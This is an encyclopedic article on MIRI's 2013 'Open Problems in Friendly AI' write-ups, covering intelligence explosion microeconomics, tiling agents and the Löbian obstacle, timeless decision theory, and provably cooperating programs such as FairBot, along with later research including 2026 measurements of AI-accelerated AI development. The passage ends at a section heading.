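# MIRI's 2013 "Open Problems in Friendly AI" write-ups

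## Where the plan came from, 2011 to early 2013

"Open Problems in Friendly AI" was a series of write-ups that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2013. Each was to describe an unsolved technical problem that MIRI thought had to be solved before an artificial intelligence could safely improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and its main researcher, supplied most of the problems. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, had proposed the project in 2011. MIRI used the abbreviation OPFAI for both an "open problem in Friendly AI" and the write-up describing it.

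Yudkowsky founded the organization in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013. For its first four years it was really just Yudkowsky, as Muehlhauser recalled in MIRI's *2013 in Review*. It began to grow in 2004, and by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and built an audience through Less Wrong, a community blog about rationality and AI.

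The idea of Friendly AI is almost as old as the institute. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, first published in 2001, tried to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would make an artificial mind benevolent. By 2013 MIRI had a shorter definition: a stably self-improving AI with humane values. "Humane values" concerns what the system should want in the first place, while "stably" raises the separate problem of whether it will still want the same thing after rewriting its own code many times.

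### The proposal

Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and was running it by the end of the year. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists him as executive director from 2011 to 2015. One of his first suggestions as an intern was a technical document called "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence".

Muehlhauser took his models from mathematics and physics. In *Open Problems*, an early Less Wrong post, he recounted how Einstein's 1905 papers addressed three problems from a book by Henri Poincaré, and how mathematicians solved about half of David Hilbert's 23 problems during the twentieth century. He also pointed to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had posted open problems on his blog for readers to work on together and had a probable solution to the first within seven weeks. Friendly AI had nothing comparable, and Muehlhauser complained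 that even people able to work on it often had no clear picture of what the open problems were or how they related to each other. He wanted someone to define each problem with some precision, relate it to the others, point to existing research and suggest where to go next.

The public version followed in 2012. Muehlhauser's *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012) opened with an embarrassment: people who became persuaded that Friendly AI mattered would ask what the technical research agenda was, and the institute had not explained much of it. He named five topics that he thought safe to discuss, and said that there were several others:

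- A version of Solomonoff induction in second-order logic. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that shorter explanations count for more. It can therefore entertain only worlds that a program could simulate. Second-order logic, which can speak about all properties of things as well as about the things themselves, can describe worlds that no program could.
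- A "non-Cartesian" version of Solomonoff induction. The standard method places the reasoner outside the world it predicts, rather as Descartes set the mind apart from matter. A non-Cartesian reasoner would count itself as part of that world.
- A way of constructing utility functions from psychologically realistic models of human decisions. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is, and actual human choices are too inconsistent to yield one directly.
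- A formal account of value extrapolation, meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Muehlhauser cited an attempt by Paul Christiano, a young researcher at Berkeley.
- Microeconomic models of self-improving systems, for example of how fast such a system would gain in ability.

Two of the five, non-Cartesian induction and the economics of self-improvement, did become write-ups in 2013. The two about human values did not.

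The plan was for Yudkowsky, who Muehlhauser thought knew the problems better than anyone, to spend a month writing a sequence of posts for Less Wrong. Muehlhauser would then organize a team of, he guessed, about ten people to spend several months rewriting the posts in mainstream academic form, and the institute would publish the result, possibly in a journal. His model was a similar paper by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter on open problems in universal induction. The project was estimated to take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of Muehlhauser's, and $40,000 to pay staff, remote researchers and perhaps outside experts.

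Readers were mostly pleased, though one thought a preview of the document sounded arrogant because it implicitly likened Yudkowsky to Poincaré and Hilbert. Another asked which researchers the document was meant to influence and where the institute hoped to publish it. Muehlhauser answered that it was for every smart person who had come to care about AI risk and wanted to know the agenda. He said the venue didn't matter much, since the institute would email the document to particular people already interested.

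### What to keep secret

Muehlhauser also warned in the proposal that much of the research agenda should stay secret, for the same reasons one might hide the DNA of a "synthesized supervirus". He did not spell out the danger, but he was probably worried that a theory of how to build a safe self-improving AI would also partly explain how to build a powerful one, and that someone could use that part without the safety work.

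Readers criticized this from both sides. Under *Open Problems*, one pointed out that the Manhattan Project would never have published a list of questions whose answers would let someone build a nuclear bomb, and asked whether the institute had abandoned its old caution. Muehlhauser replied that he hoped to publish only problem definitions that would reduce the risk of human extinction. The reader objected that seemingly innocuous advances in Friendly AI might turn out to be dangerous. Muehlhauser admitted that he had no more substantive answer, and said he knew of no change in strategy. Neither of them offered a test for telling safe problems from unsafe ones.

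A reader called bryjnar made the opposite complaint in December 2011, in the discussion under *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), which Muehlhauser had posted under the username lukeprog. bryjnar asked where the progress was, and argued that the institute had to show results if it wanted funding and researchers. If it withheld them as too dangerous, bryjnar said, outsiders would reasonably suspect that it had none. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute had to publish more. He said that researchers could do quite a lot in the open, and offered the Open Problems document, then in progress, as proof that he believed it. Another reader suggested that careful work on the publishable problems could give outsiders reason to trust the work they couldn't see.

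That is probably the best defense of a partial list, but readers have to take much of it on trust. Muehlhauser later wrote that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress on Friendly AI from 2000 to 2012 than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013, which no outsider could check. Some time after the institute had changed its name, a commenter on the 2012 proposal was still "uncomfortable" with the secrecy passage and asked whether MIRI had since changed its position, and whether it could show this by pointing to material it had once withheld.

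### The groundwork of late 2012

Before the open problems, Yudkowsky wrote "Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners", an introduction to the philosophy he thought readers would need. He presented it on Less Wrong as setting up the series to come. Its contents list on the Alignment Forum starts with posts on truth and rationality, followed by causal models, then logic and mathematics, including proofs and models, nonstandard numbers and Gödel's theorems.

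Some of this was related to the agenda. The usual first-order axioms of arithmetic fit the ordinary whole numbers but also fit "nonstandard" ones. Second-order logic can rule out the nonstandard ones, which is one reason to want it for the first topic on Muehlhauser's list. Gödel's theorems on the limits of proof underlie what MIRI came to call the Löbian obstacle, which is that an AI that acts on proofs has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons in the same system.

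Twelve of the posts were out by December 6, 2012, when the institute opened its winter fundraiser. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) called them the precursor to "Open Problems in Friendly AI" and promised donors that Yudkowsky would publish that sequence in the coming months.

### From outreach to mathematics

The institute also used the fundraiser to announce a larger change. After twelve years spent largely on building a movement, it said it had succeeded "well enough to pivot to research." It now had enough supporters that some were researchers it could hire, if it had the money. It had already given up its other activities. The Center for Applied Rationality, by then a separate organization, had taken over training people in rational thinking, and Singularity University had bought the Summit. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, according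 to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

The sale also forced a name change, since the buyer and the seller both had "Singularity" in their names. The seller became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on January 30, 2013, a deliberately bland choice. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name.

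Between January and March 2013, MIRI decided what kind of research to do, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. It explained the decision that April in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. More outreach looked like poor value, partly because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do it with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Expository papers had been useful, but MIRI doubted that more would add much to what already existed and to two forthcoming works: a survey of proposals for handling AI risk, co-written by Kaj Sotala, whom MIRI had hired as a researcher in 2012, and a book on machine superintelligence by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Strategic research, on how AI will develop and what might make it go better, was still worth having but hard to buy, because few people could do it and newcomers struggled to catch up on analysis that nobody had written down clearly. That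 left research on Friendly AI itself, where MIRI thought Yudkowsky gave it an advantage.

Within Friendly AI, MIRI distinguished "philosophy problems", which are so confusing that nobody yet knows how to state them crisply, from "math problems", which somebody can state crisply enough for a mathematician to start work. Its example of a philosophy problem was the extrapolation of human values, and its example of a math problem was the Löbian obstacle. MIRI hoped to turn every philosophy problem into a math problem, and it listed precedents. Claude Shannon had done this for information and Andrey Kolmogorov for complexity. Douglas Hofstadter's idea that rational players would cooperate with players who reason as they do had led to Moshe Tennenholtz's "program equilibrium", a precise notion for programs that can read each other's code. Because these precedents are all successes, they show that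 the conversion is possible but not how often it fails. Muehlhauser conceded, while the Open Problems sequence was still forthcoming, that most of its problems were at the philosophy stage.

MIRI chose to focus on the mathematics for 2013. This shaped the series more than any other decision, because it favored the "stably" half of Friendly AI over the "humane values" half. MIRI now gave value extrapolation, which had been on the 2012 list, as an example of a problem not ready for mathematicians.

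The plan was partly meant to win attention. Strategic research depends on assumptions that other academics may not share, whereas any mathematician with the right background can quickly grasp a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without caring about AI risk. MIRI had recent evidence for this. On March 22 it had posted a draft, led by Christiano, on how a logical system might assign probabilities to its own statements. Within hours, Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had read the draft and commented on it. Gowers had won the Fields Medal, and Muehlhauser had once held up his blog as a model.

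The episode partly supports the claim. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the post that introduced the draft on Less Wrong, a reader noticed that the main theorem was trivial as printed. A prime mark was missing, and the fix was simple. Outsiders could check this work line by line, which nobody could do with an essay on the future of AI. However, another commenter found the mathematics interesting but its relevance to AI safety far from obvious, and such interest need not help with Friendly AI. Muehlhauser made the same point at the end of the year, saying that people writing for a mathematics journal could work all day on questions very close to MIRI's and produce nothing of discernible value to MIRI.

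MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, had slightly different reasons for the change. They explained them in October 2013 to three critics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky argued that civilization was not handling the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". Muehlhauser expected that some strategic questions could be answered only by people trying to design a Friendly AI. He also thought that technical problems attracted more capable people, who might then work on strategy too.

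Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and he doubted that safety had to be built into a system from the ground up. Yudkowsky answered that every self-modification is a potentially critical failure, since an error there can permanently distort the system's goals. If he was right, the design needed something close to proof wherever the system edited itself, and logicians were sensible people to recruit. The case for starting with mathematical logic was much weaker if ordinary testing and redundancy could catch such errors, as Steinhardt was more inclined to think.

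The April strategy post also shows that the original plan had shrunk. In December MIRI had promised donors a whole sequence, but in April it said that Yudkowsky was drafting an explanation of the Löbian obstacle and "may write explanations of some other open problems". It did not mention the team of ten or the formal document. Its main activity would be a series of small research workshops, following a four-person trial in November 2012 that had gone better than expected.

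Looking back on the year, Muehlhauser said the workshops and the write-ups were both meant to help MIRI find people to hire for full-time work on Friendly AI, expose more researchers to the agenda, and produce concrete progress on the problems. Exposing more researchers to the agenda had been his original purpose in 2011. Hiring had become pressing because, at the end of 2013, only one of MIRI's five full-time employees, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. Most of the problems were also in his head, so explaining them took time away from solving them.

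## The two numbered write-ups: intelligence explosion and tiling agents

MIRI numbered only two of its write-ups. The first is about how much an AI could gain by improving itself, and the second is about how it could keep its goals while doing so. Only the first problem was among the five topics on Muehlhauser's 2012 list.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), first posted as a draft in April, treated Good's conclusion as an open quantitative question. An AI can use its intelligence to become more intelligent, by getting more or faster computers or by improving its own algorithms. The further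 improvement it gets is the return on cognitive reinvestment, and Good's conclusion depends on how large that return is.

Yudkowsky introduced the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. Yudkowsky said he meant the reactor as a simple case to start from, not as an argument by analogy.

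Some made-up numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose an AI improves itself by 10 points on some scale of ability, and each point gained lets it find k more points in the next round. If k is 0.5, the later gains are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If k is 1.1, the later gains are 11, 12.1, 13.3 and so on, and after 50 rounds the total is over 11,000. People would have 50 years to react if each round took a year, but only 50 days if each took a day.

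In one of the three positions Yudkowsky described, the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because most problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself then gets back only about log(w). For example, if w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds don't change the third decimal place.

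In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. No single AI matters much in this scenario next to a world economy of billions of people, so growth speeds up gradually as AIs take over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. In the "intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky thought most likely, k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. Humans have never been able to use the gains from science to make their brains bigger or faster, but an AI could rewrite its software or get more servers without waiting for anyone to build a new factory.

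Yudkowsky had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a graph of computing power followed the same steady trend even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. If human researchers double computer speeds every 18 months, then researchers who themselves run on computers should need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, and speeds would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe these numbers, but he thought progress should at least become much faster than the old trend.

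One reader of the draft objected that computers already did much of chip design, yet progress had not exploded, because humans still did the rest and set the pace. Even with no humans involved, the chip factories would still have to be built, and each generation of factories costs more than the last. This is a good objection to the chip example, but a weaker one when applied to improvements in software.

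### Evidence from brain size, and a way to test it

Some of Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%, and further thinking brought little advantage, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. But hominid brains grew while their algorithms were improving. Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms had made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. He also pointed out that the evolution of modern humans from *Australopithecus* did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size.

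This counts against the claim that every step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. It shows little else, and Yudkowsky admitted that he could infer very little from it about the actual size of the returns. Evolution selects for surviving offspring, so fossils can't separate how much a bigger brain improves thinking from how much better thinking helps an animal reproduce.

It is also unclear why brains stopped growing. Yudkowsky doubted that childbirth set a hard limit, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive. A reader replied that in a species at the limit, most mothers would survive but some would die, as many did before modern medicine. If so, the size of the birth canal may have stopped brains from growing, a limit that would not apply to an AI.

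Other historical curves point in different directions. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in its rating, but exponentially more investment by Intel produced exponentially better chips. Anyone can pick the precedent that suits their view. Yudkowsky wanted people to describe the underlying causes instead, in three steps:

1. Each side writes its position as a set of growth curves that relate investment to output, and specifies which past observations would rule out which curves.
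2. Someone puts these models into a common format, so that readers can see which assumptions lead to which outcomes.
3. Researchers assign probabilities to a broad range of curves, update them on history and calculate what the remaining curves predict for self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky himself used the method informally. He argued that if the difficulty of designing chips rose steeply enough to stop an AI from accelerating, it should also have held human engineers to much slower progress than they made. Anyone who expects a fizzle would have to explain why the difficulty jumps just when AIs begin to do the research. That is a fair challenge, though the easy discoveries could happen to run out around then. Yudkowsky thought that early models would probably return the answer "Dunno", and that the whole project would take at least a PhD thesis.

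Several readers welcomed the attempt to discuss causes explicitly, but many disliked how the draft was written. It began with how Isadore Jacob Gudak became I. J. Good, and one reader gave up after a few paragraphs. Others complained about a remark on MIRI's lack of money, a citation of Wikipedia and a series of logarithms that did not converge. One asked who the intended audience was, since most of the report read like a blog post. Another thought a competent technical writer could have made the draft fit for a journal within a week. Yudkowsky made some of the suggested changes. The September version moves Good's change of name to a footnote and uses a different formula, but it is still almost 90 pages long before the references.

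### What researchers now measure

In 2013 no AI did enough AI research for anyone to measure the returns directly, but by 2026 researchers had begun to measure them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying the AI developer Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

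The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggested that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may be a one-time gain that OpenAI had already made, rather than the result of help from AI agents. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models and AI agents were too weak to have helped much, and Anthropic's speed-up looks similar. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it attributes an acceleration on three of four measures to reasoning models. METR itself thought factors other than AI assistance had probably mattered more in late 2025.

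Another measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

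A Less Wrong user, gw (2026), objected in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then around March 2026 applied two years of accumulated research at once before using computing power it had in reserve. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and AI need not have sped up the research. Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out part of what makes a model capable, because it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

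Even a real doubling of the pace would not settle whether k is above 1, because AI assistance could double the speed of research once and then stop adding to it. If the acceleration compounds instead, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

To judge which is more likely, *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson found the first link much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind only a little about the second, because research also needs computing power for experiments. A twofold speed-up had already happened without a shortage of computing power stopping it, but a shortage could still come later.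 He also found the third link somewhat stronger than he had thought, and became moderately more confident overall of an intelligence explosion.

This is close to what Yudkowsky had asked for, with a separate curve for each cause and evidence about each. In July 2026, Whitfill and Cunningham's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* presented a formal model of whether such feedback could make the acceleration self-sustaining.

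### Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

An AI that kept improving itself would need a way to decide which of its many possible rewrites to accept. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which they released as a draft in June 2013 and revised in October. They treated self-modification as a special case of building another agent. A tiling agent has a decision rule that approves building successors with the same design and goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

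The agents in the tiling agents write-up act only on mathematical proofs. Yudkowsky was concerned that small risks add up when an AI rewrites itself many times. For example, if each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. A proof adds no separate risk at each step, provided that its axioms are true, though Yudkowsky did not expect proofs to make an AI perfectly safe. Proofs also suit the inside of a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world.

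Let T be the formal theory in which the agent reasons, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, and let G be its goal. The trouble then arises in five steps:

1. The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves G.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and reasons in the same theory. It cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, because the main reason to build a cleverer successor is that it will think of things its builder has not.
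3. The agent does know one thing about any action b that the successor takes, which is that T proves that b achieves G.
4. To approve the successor, the agent has to get from "T proves that b achieves G" to "b achieves G". It has to do this within T, for actions it has never examined.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks this move. If T proves "if T proves this sentence, the sentence is true", then T already proves the sentence.

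The agent can therefore trust T's proof of a statement only where it could prove the statement anyway. It would have to check every action itself, and then it might as well not build the successor. Nor can it use a theory that simply assumes all its own proofs to be correct. That assumption would cover the sentence "0 = 1" too, and by Löb's theorem the theory would then prove that 0 = 1. This is the Löbian obstacle. (The same theorem can also be useful: a program called FairBot relies on it to cooperate with other programs.)

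### Partial ways round it

The simplest remedy is to give each agent a stronger theory than its successor. Let T1 be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the same assumption about T1, and so on. Each theory adds this assumption only about the one below it, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. An agent that reasons in T2 can build one that reasons in T1, which can build one that reasons in T, but the last agent cannot trust any successor. An AI that starts with T100 can make 100 such rewrites, and its mathematics gets weaker each time.

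Herreshoff found a "waterfall", an endless descending sequence of theories. Each theory trusts the next if a condition holds, for example that none of the first n possible proofs shows a contradiction in standard set theory. Every theory can confirm the condition for its own n, but none can prove that it holds for all n. The drawback is that the agents have to remain ignorant of the consistency of set theory, which is probably true. If they all added it to their axioms, their theories would become contradictory.

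Another remedy, parametric polymorphism, takes its name from programming, where it means writing code that works for many types of data. All the agents use one theory containing an unspecified whole number, κ, which roughly counts the remaining levels of trust. If the theory proves something about κ, and κ is above zero, an agent may conclude that the same thing holds for κ − 1. It can then trust a successor one level down. Because κ never gets a specific value, the successor's theory is identical to its builder's and doesn't visibly weaken.

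The guarantee is weaker, however, because an agent can prove only that its successors will respect the goal until κ runs out. People can make κ large enough to cover any finite number of rewrites, but the agents never prove that the goal is safe forever.

These constructions work where one can prove what an action will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended them to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, but they described their extension to probabilities as very crude. An agent cannot rely on a successor's probable beliefs the way it could rely on theorems, because new evidence can make a probable belief improbable but cannot undo a proof.

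An agent with limited computing power cannot always find the best possible action, so its decision rule cannot require one, but a rule that accepts any good enough action is too weak. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed that an AI switch to new code when it can prove that switching is better than carrying on, but Yudkowsky thought this rule was underspecified. The paper left open what basic decision rule a self-modifying agent should use under uncertainty.

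### Whether the model fits

Yudkowsky conceded that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but defended it with a comparison to chess. A program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. Knowing this does not tell anyone how to build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But someone who could not describe even the unlimited program would be confused about what playing chess involves, and could hardly build a practical one. He admitted that he could not be certain the same was true of self-modification. I think the comparison leaves out a difficulty, because the rules of chess are known, while it is debatable how self-modification should be simplified.

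In a comment on the draft, Jonah Sinick doubted that a sequence of very similar agents was a good model, though he had not read the technical parts. He compared it to lengthening one's arms by grafting on slivers of tissue, when one could grow a pair of long arms in a laboratory and attach them in one operation. Yudkowsky replied that some modifications would be large but many gains might come from small ones, and that neither kind should force the AI to change its goals or the mathematics it believes in.

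That answers part of the objection, because even a single large rewrite runs into the Löbian obstacle if the new version reasons in the old theory. But if an AI needs only a few rewrites, the case for insisting on proof is weaker, because small risks have less chance to add up and people could examine each rewrite more closely.

### Later work on tiling

The main later advance was logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced it in 2016. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where traders bet on each statement. They count as reasonable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

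A reasoner that meets this standard learns to trust its own future beliefs, in a precise sense. It also becomes confident that its theory will not produce a contradiction in proofs up to any specified computable length. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because high confidence is not proof. The known algorithm is far too slow to use, and many of the guarantees hold only in the long run. Logical induction is also a theory of what to believe, so it does not by itself supply the decision rule that the 2013 paper lacked.

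Abram Demski, who worked on tiling at MIRI, eventually lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought that probabilistic results could be strong enough and that their solutions looked much less suspicious. A 2025 result concerns "updateless" agents, which choose the policy that looks best from their starting point and do not revise it as evidence comes in. Such an agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, roughly because its original policy could already have included whatever a modified version would do. This reasoning works only if other parties respond to what the agent does and not to how its code is written. The agent may still be indifferent between modifying itself and staying as it is.

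In *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025), James Payor, still using proofs, suggested that basic tiling can work if an agent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of trying to prove safety directly. This requirement is closer to what the builder knows at step 3, before Löb's theorem becomes a problem. A reader of the 2013 paper had similarly proposed that the builder check only that its successor never acts without a safety proof in T and never builds anything that does. The drawback, as the reader saw it, was that no agent in the sequence could then adopt a better logic than T.

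## The later write-ups: decision theory, cooperation and naturalized induction

In MIRI's review of 2013, Muehlhauser listed four problems that had been written up: decision theory, tiling agents, robust cooperation and naturalized induction. He regarded the intelligence explosion paper as strategy research, so he did not count it as a problem in Friendly AI.

### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

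Decision theorists often test their theories on Newcomb's problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

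Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. People who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one. Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what the action itself brings about. The choice can't change whether the million is there, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so CDT recommends taking both, and people who follow it usually leave with $1,000.

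Alex Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2013) compared EDT and CDT with timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky had described in an earlier 117-page report. MIRI (2013) announced the paper on April 19 as a shorter and more precise account of TDT. The paper worked through one case that EDT gets wrong and one that CDT gets wrong. It left Newcomb's problem itself to Yudkowsky's report, where TDT takes one box.

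His example for EDT assumes that a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes some of them ill. Suppose the illness is 100 times as bad as enjoying cats is good, and that 10% of cat lovers have it but only 5% of other people. EDT then recommends avoiding cats because liking them is evidence of having the illness, even though avoiding them cures nobody. CDT ignores the correlation and recommends keeping the cats.

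His example for CDT was the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, so CDT always defects, and two CDT players get 2 each when they could have had 3.

TDT calculates in the same way as CDT but adds "logical nodes" to the agent's model of the world. Altair explained this with two ancient calculators, one Mayan and one Chinese, that multiply the same pair of six-digit numbers without affecting each other. Once an observer has checked that both machines work, an ordinary causal diagram treats their answers as independent, although they must match. Yudkowsky's remedy was to add a node for the result of the multiplication itself, with an arrow to each machine.

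A TDT agent treats its decision as the result of a calculation that other agents may also be running. It cooperates with another TDT agent because both will make the same choice. If the opponent only might reason the same way, then with the payoffs above, cooperating is better when the chance of a matching choice is over 75%. A TDT agent defects against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally.

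Altair conceded that nobody had an algorithm for deciding where logical nodes belong or what probabilities to attach to them. An AI would also have to infer a causal diagram that includes itself from raw data, and assign probabilities to mathematical facts it had not yet worked out. Logical induction later helped with assigning probabilities to those facts. The lack of an algorithm for placing logical nodes is the most serious gap, because a person who places them by hand has already decided which agents reason alike, which largely determines the answer.

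Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, proposed a successor to TDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017). Under this theory, an agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. They argued that such an agent earns more than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem and more than an EDT agent in a problem much like the one about cats. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. Schwarz published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* and added that he thought the theory was wrong.

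The dispute is partly about what counts as doing well. Altair called a decision correct if it maximized expected utility, but admitted that intuition helps to judge what that means. A defender of CDT can say that the predictor pays people to be irrational, and that anyone already facing the boxes still gains $1,000 by taking both.

### Robust cooperation

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) is about programs that can read each other's code. Each program can try to prove what the other will do, so no one has to guess whether they reason alike. The paper came out of MIRI's three-week workshop in April 2013. Muehlhauser cited it under the name of Patrick LaVictoire, one of its six authors, but the 2014 version lists them alphabetically.

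Economists and computer scientists already knew of a program, which the paper calls CliqueBot, that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it is brittle, because adding a comment to one copy's code makes the two copies defect against each other. Simulating the opponent does not work either, at least in the simplest form, because two programs that simulate each other never finish running.

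FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in the usual axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, and mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Vladimir Slepnev had shown that they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first:

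1. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if there is a proof of B, then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would supply a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the two programs' code, so the axioms of arithmetic prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove "A and B" outright. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

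The theorem that stops a tiling agent from trusting its successor therefore lets two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different languages or use somewhat different axioms. FairBot is also unexploitable if its axioms prove only true statements, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate.

FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Altair had already objected that this "wastes" cooperation, since TDT would defect. Barasz and colleagues defended defecting against CooperateBot, which may seem harsh, by comparing it to how people treat a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might start an outbreak. It almost certainly won't, but nobody feels obliged to infect friends in return.

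PrudentBot fixes this by adding a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and will also defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes only if PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger theory for that test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. To show that no such proof exists, PrudentBot has to assume that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, which by Gödel's theorem they cannot prove themselves. With this assumption, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and remains unexploitable.

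PrudentBot is not the best possible program, and no program can be in the strongest sense, because an opponent can always punish it for some arbitrary feature of its code. The paper left open what happens when programs must choose between several good outcomes, or when three programs must agree on how to divide a prize. It explicitly did not claim to show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. The players would need a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly an enormous amount of computation.

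### Later work on programs that read each other

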